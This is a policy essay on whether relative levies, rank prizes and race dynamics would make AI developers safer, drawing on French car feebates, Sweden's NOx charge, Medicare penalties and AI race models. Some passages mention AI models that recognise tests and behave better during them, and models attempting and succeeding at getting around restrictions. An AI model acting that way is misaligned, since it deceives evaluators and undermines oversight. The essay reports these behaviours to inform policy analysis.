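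Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't communicate or collude, which is a strong assumption for a handful of AI companies that compete year after year and can test one another's released models. Fleckinger and colleagues cite Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul's (2005) study of a fruit farm, where the average worker became 50% more productive when the farm stopped basing pay on comparisons with other workers. Under the old pay scheme, the workers had been able to watch one another and enforce a slower pace.

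A government could make collusion less attractive by offering a larger prize, but this may be expensive. In the audit example, suppose a developer is rewarded only when it passes and its rival fails. By Fleckinger and colleagues' formulas, the reward would have to be four times as large to stop the developers from agreeing to take no care and share any winnings.

A cheaper option might be for the government never to let the benchmark become more lenient than it was the year before. Developers that relaxed their safety efforts together would then all have to pay. This requires a test whose scores are comparable from year to year, which is hard to maintain when the models and the attacks on them keep changing.

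Another option is to reward developers only when all of them do well, which gives each a reason to monitor the others. In Fleckinger and colleagues' analysis of repeated contests, this can cost less than paying for relative performance, even without collusion, unless luck that affects everyone alike plays a large role. But a careful developer would lose its reward if a rival was careless, which could be hard to defend politically.

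### Noisy scores and harm to rivals

Noise weakens the incentive to be safe. If the standard deviation of each error doubled to 10 points, an extra point would be worth $280 million instead of $560 million. The government could make up for this by doubling the gap between the prizes. (Very precise tests cause a different problem, since a tiny lead then guarantees the prize and the contest may have no stable outcome.)

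A larger prize doesn't help when the test is biased towards one developer. If one model can recognise tests and behaves better during them, but its rival can't recognise them, the error affects only one score. Comparing the scores then doesn't cancel the error, and the less safe developer could win every year.

A contestant can also win by making its rival do worse. Since only the difference between the scores matters, taking a point off the rival's score is worth the same $560 million as adding one to its own. A developer might hire away its rival's safety staff, or keep a useful safety technique secret. Levies based on the size of the gap have the same flaw. If Z's benchmark is the average of X and Y, Z gains $1 billion when X's risk rate rises by 0.2 points. Fleckinger and colleagues point to experiments in which contestants sabotage one another, and conclude that group rewards are better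 at encouraging contestants to help each other.

Some attacks on rivals would be useful. A developer that reports a real flaw in another's model may prompt a repair that nobody else would have. Secrecy is probably the more serious problem, because a safety technique shared with every developer could lower total risk without changing anyone's rank. The government could pay for shared research separately, perhaps through a tax credit like the one Eyal and Arbel propose, but the payment would have to be worth more to a developer than staying ahead.

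### The appeal of a levy that raises no money

A relative levy whose charges and payouts sum to zero is easier to defend politically than a tax. Developers can't object that it takes money out of the industry, and the safer ones have a reason to support it because they gain from it. That could matter to a government that worries about falling behind China.

Comparing developers also gives the government less reason to cheat. An employer that pays bonuses for good work can save money by claiming that the work was bad. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that a fixed pool of prizes removes this temptation, because the employer pays the same total whatever it says about each worker. Similarly, a government that taxed risk could raise more money by exaggerating it, but under a relative levy, exaggerating every developer's risk would raise no extra money.

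Giving the money back has a drawback. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the gap between the prizes determines effort, while the level of the prizes determines who takes part. If a government charged every developer an extra $3 billion, developers would work just as hard on safety, but any that expected to earn less than that would leave the market. A levy that returns all its revenue doesn't put this pressure on developers to leave, even those that do more harm than their business is worth.

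Holmstrom found a related problem in teams that share the results of their joint work. Each member is tempted to leave the effort to the others, and controlling this requires an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments don't balance. AI developers also produce total risk jointly, but a levy that hands back all its revenue keeps the payments balanced.

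## Does total harm fall when each producer becomes safer or cleaner?

Total harm falls only if the cut in the rate, meaning harm per unit of activity, outweighs the growth in activity. Growth of 4.2% cancels a 4% cut in the rate. Several industries have had schemes that reward a low rate for long enough to compare changes in the rate with changes in activity. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides uses the same formula as the rate levy. French car taxes, Chinese carbon permits and American hospital penalties resemble the levy less closely.

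### Cleaner cars in France, and more of them

In January 2008 France began giving rebates to people who bought cars with low carbon dioxide emissions and charging fees to people who bought cars with high emissions. Buyers of cars that emitted 101 to 120 grams per kilometre received €700. Buyers of cars that emitted 131 to 160 grams got no rebate and paid no fee. Above 160 grams, the fee rose in steps from €200 to €2,600.

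Buyers responded quickly. Cars in the €700 class rose from about a fifth of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly half by early 2009. *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin, 2013) estimates the effect on emissions by comparing sales in the autumn of 2007 with sales the following spring. It leaves out the winter, when many people rushed to buy polluting cars before the fee began.

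The average emissions of new cars fell by only about 4%. Many buyers made only a small change, for instance choosing a car that emitted 120 grams per kilometre instead of 121 or 122, which raised their rebate from €200 to €700. The scheme also increased sales by an estimated 13.2%, even though the economy was slowing and fuel prices were rising.

The table shows the estimated change in emissions, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per quarter. The long run is the point at which new cars have replaced the whole fleet.

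| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to cleaner cars | −81 | −911 |
| More driving, because cleaner cars use less fuel | +6 | +499 |
| More cars on the road | +11 | +1,734 |
| Manufacturing the extra cars | +232 | +232 |
| Changes in how long people keep their cars | | −506 |
| Net effect | +169 | +1,048 |

In the long run, the scheme raises total car emissions by 9.2%, though it would have lowered them if the number of cars had stayed the same. The shift to cleaner cars cut emissions by 911,000 tonnes a quarter, and extra driving offset a little over half of that. The larger fleet added far more emissions than the remaining reduction.

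The long-run estimate is much less certain than the short-run one. It projects a few months of sales over a fleet in which cars last about 20 years, and its standard error is a third of the estimate. It also leaves out carmakers' efforts to design cleaner cars. But when the researchers assumed that all new cars would emit 5% less, they still estimated that the scheme raised emissions by more than 750,000 tonnes a quarter. They also ran the analysis as if the scheme had started a year earlier and found no significant effect, so seasonal swings in car sales probably don't explain the result.

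France is a harsh test of the idea, though, because its scheme ended up subsidising cars. The government expected the fees to pay for the rebates, but so many people bought cleaner cars that it lost €285 million in 2008. A levy benchmarked to the current average couldn't run such a deficit, because the benchmark would tighten as buyers switched. It could still increase sales if the rebates attracted more buyers than the fees put off.

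D'Haultfœuille and colleagues blame the generous rebates and the lenient benchmark rather than feebates in general. They simulated a version that paid €200 instead of €700 to the most popular class and nothing to the class below it. In this simulation, long-run emissions fell by about 43,000 tonnes a quarter, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be an increase. They mainly advise designing feebates so that total sales don't rise.

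### Rising and falling totals in Sweden

*Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that plants under the charge halved their NOx emissions per unit of energy between 1992 and 2007. But their energy production rose by 77%, and their total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year.

The constant total is misleading because the scheme grew from about 200 plants to about 400 as the government brought in smaller ones. These plants were already polluting before they joined, but their emissions hadn't been counted. For the total to stay constant, the original plants must have cut their emissions by as much as the new ones added.

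Figures since 2000 are easier to compare because the scheme's current size threshold was in place by then, although the number of boilers and other production units in it still changes from year to year. *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), from Sweden's environmental protection agency, Naturvårdsverket, lists these figures by year.

| | Production units | Energy (GWh) | Emissions per MWh | Total emissions |
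|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 363 | 51,399 | 0.248 kg | 12,765 tonnes |
| 2003 | 414 | 66,136 | 0.239 kg | 15,836 tonnes |
| 2010 | 475 | 85,476 | 0.191 kg | 16,337 tonnes |
| 2024 | 415 | 65,217 | 0.176 kg | 11,453 tonnes |

Between 2000 and 2010, emissions per unit of energy fell by 23%, but energy production grew by 66%, so total emissions rose by 28%. In 2024, almost the same number of units produced almost the same amount of energy as in 2003, but emitted 28% less. Total emissions can therefore fall substantially under a relative charge, at least when activity isn't growing.

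Total emissions fell by 30% from their 2010 peak, mainly because plants produced 24% less energy. Emissions per unit of energy fell by only 8%. The charge probably had little to do with the drop in production, since it gives an average plant no reason to produce less.

The charge probably caused much of the improvement in the rate. Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the charge's first three years. A survey of 114 plants found that about a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators could make them by fine-tuning combustion. The law also made plants measure their emissions continuously, so operators could see whether an adjustment had worked.

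Emissions outside the scheme support the same conclusion. Nitrogen oxide emissions from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from other industrial processes, which are exempt from the charge, have fallen by about 18%. Naturvårdsverket suggests that the exempt processes improved less because nothing like the charge applied to them. This comparison isn't conclusive, because process emissions may be harder to reduce and some industrial combustion is exempt too. Sweden also uses permits to limit individual plants' emissions, so it has never relied on the relative charge alone.

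An industry can gain money from the scheme even if it produces a large share of the emissions. In 2024, power and heating plants produced nearly half of the emissions in the scheme but received 35 million kronor more than they paid. Wood-processing plants produced 9% of the emissions and paid 23 million kronor more than they received. The power and heating plants gained because they emitted less than half as much per unit of energy as the wood-processing plants, and the formula rewards low emissions per unit of energy regardless of total emissions.

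Emissions per unit of energy have also stopped falling and were almost the same in 2024 as in 2014. Naturvårdsverket expects Sweden to need more electricity and heat, but the country has promised to cut its total nitrogen oxide emissions by 66% between 2005 and 2030. The agency says that meeting this target will take further measures. The government plans to extend the charge to the pulp-mill boilers that cause most of the exempt process emissions.

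### Why China is moving to absolute caps

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, also regulates plants by their emissions per unit of output. Plants receive free permits for each megawatt-hour of coal power or tonne of steel they produce. Suppose power plants received permits for 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A plant that emitted exactly this much would need no extra permits even if it doubled its output, because its free permits would double too. Cleaner plants can sell their spare permits to dirtier ones, which have to buy more.

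Emissions covered by the market rose 16%, from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024, according to ministry figures reported by S&P Global. The permits may have slowed the increase, but nothing in the rules prevented it. Bloomberg, quoted in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 4 September 2025* (2025), describes the system as one that "allows emissions to rise over time."

In August 2025 the Chinese leadership published a plan to change this. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline to advance low-carbon transition, strengthen national carbon trading market* (2025), the market is to cover all major industrial sectors by 2027 and be based on a cap on total emissions by 2030. GMT8 Press' *Central Office, State Office* (2025) reports that caps will start in 2027 with industries whose emissions are already fairly stable. A cap will presumably disrupt these industries least.

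*Opinions on Advancing the Green and Low-Carbon Transition* (General Office of the CPC Central Committee and General Office of the State Council, 2025) gives broad official reasons for the market, presenting it as a tool for responding to climate change and making the economy greener. Caixin Global (2025) links the caps to a wider Chinese policy called dual control, which sets targets for both total carbon emissions and emissions per unit of output.

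China's government began with a standard for each unit of output and later decided that it also needed a limit on the total. If China keeps to the timetable, its market has no absolute caps in 2026, so it can't yet show whether caps will work better.

### A penalty for the worst quarter of hospitals

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, penalises the hospitals that rank worst on patient safety. It ranks them by how often patients develop certain conditions during their stay, such as bedsores, infections and blood clots after surgery. The quarter with the highest rates lose 1% of their Medicare payments for inpatient care, according to IHPI's *New analysis outlines policy considerations for improving federal Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. Because the penalty depends on rank, a quarter of hospitals would still lose money if every hospital became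 twice as safe.

Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition*, tested whether paying the penalty made hospitals safer. They used Medicare records from 3,238 hospitals and regression discontinuity, which compares hospitals just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same safety scores, so if the hospitals that paid later improve more, the penalty is the likely reason.

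The penalty brought no significant change in the hospital-acquired conditions it targeted, or in 30-day readmissions or deaths, according to AONL's *Study finds HAC penalties not associated with fewer readmissions*. It also fell more heavily on hospitals with many disadvantaged patients, which Sankaran and colleagues warned could make health care less equal.

However, if the threat of a penalty made every hospital more careful, comparing hospitals on either side of the cut-off would miss that effect. Even a hospital that has just escaped the penalty has good reason to worry about next year's ranking.

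Researchers have to look at trends over time to detect an effect on all hospitals, and the trends are mixed. Among a large group of Michigan hospitals, hospital-acquired conditions fell from 133.4 to 122.2 per 1,000 discharges after the programme began. But conditions that carried no penalty improved more than penalised ones, which suggests hospitals were getting safer anyway. Elsewhere, some researchers have found that the targeted conditions declined faster after the government announced the programme.

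The weak results may be due to the penalty's design rather than to penalties in general. A loss of 1% is small, and a hospital in the middle of the ranking can improve a lot without changing what it pays. Slawomirski, Otahal and colleagues (2025) reported a more hopeful result in *Financial penalty associated with a decline in hospital-acquired complications in Australia*, although an association doesn't establish that the penalty caused the decline.

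Hospitals also differ from cars and power plants because nobody wants them to reduce harm by treating fewer patients. A hospital that treats twice as many people at the same complication rate causes twice as many complications, but it probably also does far more good. A rate is a sensible target when society wants the activity to grow, and people disagree about whether that is true of building more powerful AI.

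### The safest AI company gets a C+

No levy is in force for AI, so there is no evidence from AI about what a levy would do. There are examples of an AI company leading its peers on safety, or improving its own safety record, while the level of risk remains a concern. These examples rely partly on what the companies say about themselves.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, the category for the most extreme risks, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

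A rank prize would have gone to Anthropic regardless of these grades. A levy that used the average score of about 1.27 as its benchmark would have paid even Meta, which scored 1.32 overall (a D+) and got an F for existential safety.

A company can also rise in a safety ranking while the industry gets worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Meta still rose from sixth to fourth, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

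The grades measure what companies do about safety, and nobody knows how closely that relates to the chance of a catastrophe. The institute's panel of independent reviewers can judge only what companies publish, what they choose to disclose in a survey and what outsiders can find out.

### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

Anthropic's assessments of its own models show that risk can rise even when a model behaves better. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, meaning roughly the one most likely to behave as its developers intended. Yet it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." The rating covers harm the model might cause by acting on its own, not deliberate misuse by people.

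Anthropic gave two main reasons for the higher risk. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, particularly at programming and cybersecurity, which made it better at getting around restrictions, and people were letting it do more work without supervision. Anthropic had improved its monitoring, but it had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were a serious danger with this model, but said the same standard of care wouldn't be good enough for much more capable ones.

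An invented example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose an old model tries to get around a restriction in ten of every million tasks and succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Its successor tries in five of every million but succeeds in four attempts out of ten. The new model tries half as often but succeeds twice per million tasks instead of once. If people also give it three times as many tasks, the total number of successes rises sixfold.

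In this example activity has grown, as it did in France and in Sweden before 2010. The risk rate has also risen, even though the most obvious measure of safety, the rate of attempted misbehaviour, has improved. Under a levy based on this measure, the developer would receive money for the new model. Greater capability can make each failure of an AI system more dangerous, whereas cutting a car's emissions per kilometre can't make each gram of carbon dioxide more harmful.

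Anthropic's ratings have changed little since then. In February, before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible." Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 kept the April rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. It also said that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview," as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

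Readers can't tell from this wording whether the risk has risen since April, because it compares Opus 5 only with models from before Mythos Preview. Also, nobody can add up several "very low" ratings to find the total risk from all the models in use.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for keeping models aligned. He considers the absence of a disaster so far only modest evidence against this. Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview rating fits his argument. The company gave greater capability as a reason for the higher risk and said it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low.

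## What happens when developers are also racing for the lead?

A developer that slows down to be safe may lose customers, investors and its place at the frontier to a rival that doesn't. The levy formulas include what a developer would pay for adding hazard but not what it would gain by beating its rivals, which may be much larger.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a measure of how much it minds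 losing.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leading team is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.2. Losing to the leader is also worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the second team has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by undercutting, so the leader stays at 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

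In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a large lead can be careful, while a close race forces even the leader to take risks. More competitors usually increase the danger. If enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%.

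Making the prize smaller would help. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes that the losers also care about. Suppose the winner donates half, and every team values donated profits at 80% of profits it keeps. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader in the example raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The scheme makes losing less bad, but it doesn't charge developers for the risk they create.

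People also often take risks in simplified races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants frequently chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk of a private setback was 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game, in which an unsafe company moves 1.5 steps per round instead of one but increases its risk of a setback, which matters only if it finishes first. A game this simple is weak evidence about real companies, but it suggests that a large private risk may not be enough to stop a race.

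### What a month of delay is worth

The Armstrong model can't show how much racing speeds developers up. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race in his model runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capabilities research. The developers share the hazard, since a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all of them. They also compete for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

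Going slower lowers hazard by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also raises hazard by keeping dangerous systems in use for more months. With Gan's figures, the first effect is larger, so delay lowers hazard overall. He calls the reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V.

Suppose one of three equal developers considers waiting a month. Its *stake* is the value it expects to have at the end of the race.

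- The developer adds only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting saves V/3.
- Waiting costs it 0.25% of its stake, because later profits are worth less than earlier ones.
- Waiting also costs it 2.5% of its stake, because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize.

The developer waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle. For any number of equal developers, the race settles at the speed where

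V = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of developers, k is the contest's sensitivity to timing, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The symbol r now stands for the monthly discount rate instead of the risk rate. Gan sets r at 0.25% and p at one half. He sets k at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

A common rule that delayed all three developers by a month would save the full V without changing anyone's chance of winning. The only cost would be the 0.25% lost because profits arrive a month later. The developers' joint profits are therefore highest where V equals r, which is 1/33 of the threshold each developer faces in the race.

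### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table shows how these hurdles affect the length of the race and the chance of catastrophe. Every developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research throughout.

| | Hurdle | Computing power for capability research | Length of race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no advantage from arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
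| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this model nearly bans capability research. AI still advances because the stock of computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up the remaining research. A government that could delay the race by only a year would face a 47% chance of catastrophe.

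Removing the advantage of arriving early cuts risk by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point reduction from the common rule. But racing for that advantage does so much damage partly because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If each developer first had to count all of its own hazard, risk would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the advantage afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the advantage accounts for about 65% of the reduction.

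The hurdle also rises with the number of developers. With the prize and the rest of the model unchanged, it is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two developers use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% risk, while four use the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk.

If all developers published their capability findings immediately, no one could get ahead, so they would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, they would probably delay some releases and keep other research private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

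### Safer developers go faster

A levy on risk rates is meant to make developers invest more in safety. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. The developers respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring risk down to 4.1%.

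Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more safety knowledge and developers kept their original speed, risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would speed up, so risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Audits might lead developers to do more or better safety research, but each would still face the 8.25% hurdle, so Gan concludes that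 the accord wouldn't slow the race. He doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

Several AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, but one developer slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule. If one developer cut its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. Risk would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would achieve. A safety reward that persuaded only one developer to slow down would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

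### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan took the 18 months that racing developers take and the 75% chance of catastrophe they face from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose k so that the model would reproduce that share. The model itself produces only the outcomes under a common rule and the other alternatives.

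He also reports a case in which full-speed development carries a 25% risk. The common rule then lowers risk to 3.8%, and developers spend 0.72% of their computing power on capability research. His formula for arrival dates implies that this race would last about 48 months. The racing hurdle is 6.9 times the common rule's, rather than 33 times, and the contest accounts for less than half of the reduction on average. The argument for slowing down still holds in this case, but much less is at stake.

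The calibration fails for some other inputs. No value of k gives a racing share of 50% if the race would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if full-speed risk is below about 12%. In the model, developers can't change their research share during the race, customers' benefits don't count, and the common rule serves the developers' joint profits instead of society as a whole. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the output himself.

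### Adding a levy to the race

Gan doesn't consider a levy, but his condition for the speed of the race can be extended to include one. The results below are inferred from his model.

A levy on the risk rate wouldn't change the speed of three equal developers. Each has the average rate, so none would pay more for doing more development, and the hurdle stays at 8.25%. The levy would still reward safety research, but Gan's test with a 25% safety share suggests they would use part of the gain to go faster.

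This assumes that a developer's measured risk rate doesn't rise when it speeds up. In Gan's model, faster developers add more hazard for each step in capability because they have had less time to learn. A measure that captured this would discourage speed. Every developer in the model covers the same distance, so measuring a developer's hazard per step is equivalent to measuring its contribution to total hazard. A test that counts how often a finished model helps with a cyberattack would probably miss much of the hazard added by speed.

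A levy on contributions does slow the race. Suppose the government charges each developer t times its stake for every unit of hazard and refunds the money in equal shares. If one developer waits a month, it saves V/N of hazard. This was already worth V/N of its stake, because the developer is less likely to lose everything in a catastrophe. Waiting now also cuts its charge by t × V/N, though it loses 1/N of that saving through a smaller refund. Altogether, waiting is worth

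(V/N) × (1 + t × (1 − 1/N))

The cost of waiting hasn't changed, so the race settles where

V = (N × r + k × (N − 1) × p) ÷ (1 + t × (1 − 1/N))

With three developers, the levy divides the hurdle by 1 + 2t/3. To match the common rule, it must divide it by 33, so t must be 48. Smaller levies also help, and Gan's results show how much, because he reports outcomes for several hurdles between the two extremes and equal developers with the same hurdle choose the same speed.

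| Levy per unit of hazard, as a multiple of the developer's stake | Hurdle | Length of race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25 | 4.5% | 29 months | 49% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
| 15 | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| 48 | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

A levy of 15 times the stake achieves about nine-tenths of the common rule's reduction in risk. The levy needed to match the rule also depends on the number of developers, and is about 38 times the stake with two and 55 times with four. In the case with a 25% full-speed risk, three developers would need a levy of only about 9 times the stake.

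In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm to everyone else, so a charge equal to the harm would be ten times its stake. If this charge were applied as a contribution levy, total risk would be between 12% and 33%. Even a charge that covers all the harm to outsiders is too low to match the common rule, because it doesn't cover the prize that each developer tries to take from its rivals.

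The contribution levy has a large advantage over a plain tax here, because three equal developers would owe nothing at the slow pace. They would still go slowly, since a developer that sped up would have to pay. A plain tax would match the common rule at 32 times the stake, but each developer would then owe about 64% of its stake even at the slow pace.

However, the levy for speeding up might be impossible to collect. A developer that raced at full speed while its two rivals kept to the common pace would owe about 14 times its stake. If the government billed the developer at the end, it could race anyway and go bankrupt. Requiring payment in advance would work much like a ban. A levy fixed in dollars would also weaken as developers became more valuable, since its effect depends on its size relative to the stake.

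### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, developers choose their speed once, so they can't respond if a rival breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. In its model, a safety threshold, such as the state of research into keeping AI under control, rises steadily. A catastrophe can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow as that firm gets further ahead.

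The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by abandoning it. When the danger is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels, the firms might race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. They can enforce a safe pace by threatening to race if either departs from it.

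A safety improvement can therefore help or hurt. Firms are more likely to keep to a safe pace if it makes the threshold rise faster, but racing becomes more attractive if it makes being above the threshold less dangerous. A levy on risk rates might reward both kinds of improvement. A contribution levy, which Fudenberg and Koh don't model, should make racing less attractive without making the technology more dangerous. It might not need to be very large at intermediate levels of hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that expects its rival to race forever loses only about 1.5% of its value by slowing down until the rival catches up.

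Secrecy makes cooperation harder. The longer a firm can develop a model internally before rivals see it, the larger the lead it can build. At intermediate levels of hazard, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals can increase risk. The results differ because the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but can't punish a rival for speeding up. Real developers compete for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide for a government deciding whether to publish the figures behind a levy.

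Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make a race riskier. In their model, dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. With enough firms, they race even though each expects that reaching the goal would do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

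They are more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting alone, because they expect its rivals to slow down too if it can credibly commit to going more slowly. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small and slowing down if it is large. In his main example, the prize is exactly at the boundary between these cases, so a little restraint has no effect on rivals.

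Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that giving every firm more money speeds up the race, and that it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms but raises it when there are many. With few firms, more money can leave each with enough for both safety and capabilities. A levy that leaves its revenue in the industry might therefore be safer than a plain tax when there are few firms, and more dangerous when there are many.

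### Helping one developer win

A relative levy gives the safer developer money that it could use to race. Jensen and colleagues' model of subsidies shows how this could increase risk. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A small subsidy for one developer's computing power can make a disaster more likely, because the developer spends more on performance and the race intensifies. With a large enough subsidy, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. The large subsidy has this effect only if the developer cares about beating its rivals and not about building powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

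The most cautious developer isn't always the best one to help. When the researchers define caution as expecting a disaster to be worse, they find many cases in which subsidising the less cautious developer is safer. That developer may cut safety spending to catch up if it falls behind, but has less need to if it is ahead. A more cautious rival is less likely to make such cuts when it falls behind. If the less cautious developer also has the higher risk rate, a relative levy takes money from the developer most likely to respond by cutting safety spending.

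Charging everyone more for computing power doesn't reliably reduce risk either. Among identical developers, it reduces risk only if safety gets worse when they scale up safety and performance work together. Otherwise, the higher price cuts safety research by enough to increase risk. A contribution levy would avoid this problem if it were based on a direct measure of hazard, but a levy based on computing power might not. These results come from numerical solutions under many sets of assumptions, not from mathematical proofs.

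### Can customers reward safety instead?

In some markets, competition makes companies safer without a levy. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that use a language model from a single provider, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. A safer model lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

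The model's provider may invest too little in safety, because this work benefits all its customers but the provider captures only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider could help. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety investment by leaving the businesses with less profit to spend.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and his result probably doesn't extend to it. A travel agency that pays for a safer chatbot has fewer accidents of its own. But if another developer's AI causes a catastrophe, the agency suffers along with everyone else, whichever model it bought.

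## Do AI companies already judge risk against their competitors?

Several of the largest AI companies have safety rules that take competitors into account, mostly in ways that could let a company take fewer precautions when a rival does. These rules appear in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The rules are voluntary and involve no payments, but they show what happens when developers, rather than a government, compare developers with each other.

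### A world without AI, or a rival's model?

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps novices make a biological weapon. It could compare novices who use the model with novices who have only textbooks and a search engine, or with novices who have a rival's chatbot. If the new model helps a lot and the rival's chatbot helps almost as much, the first comparison shows a large added risk and the second shows almost none.

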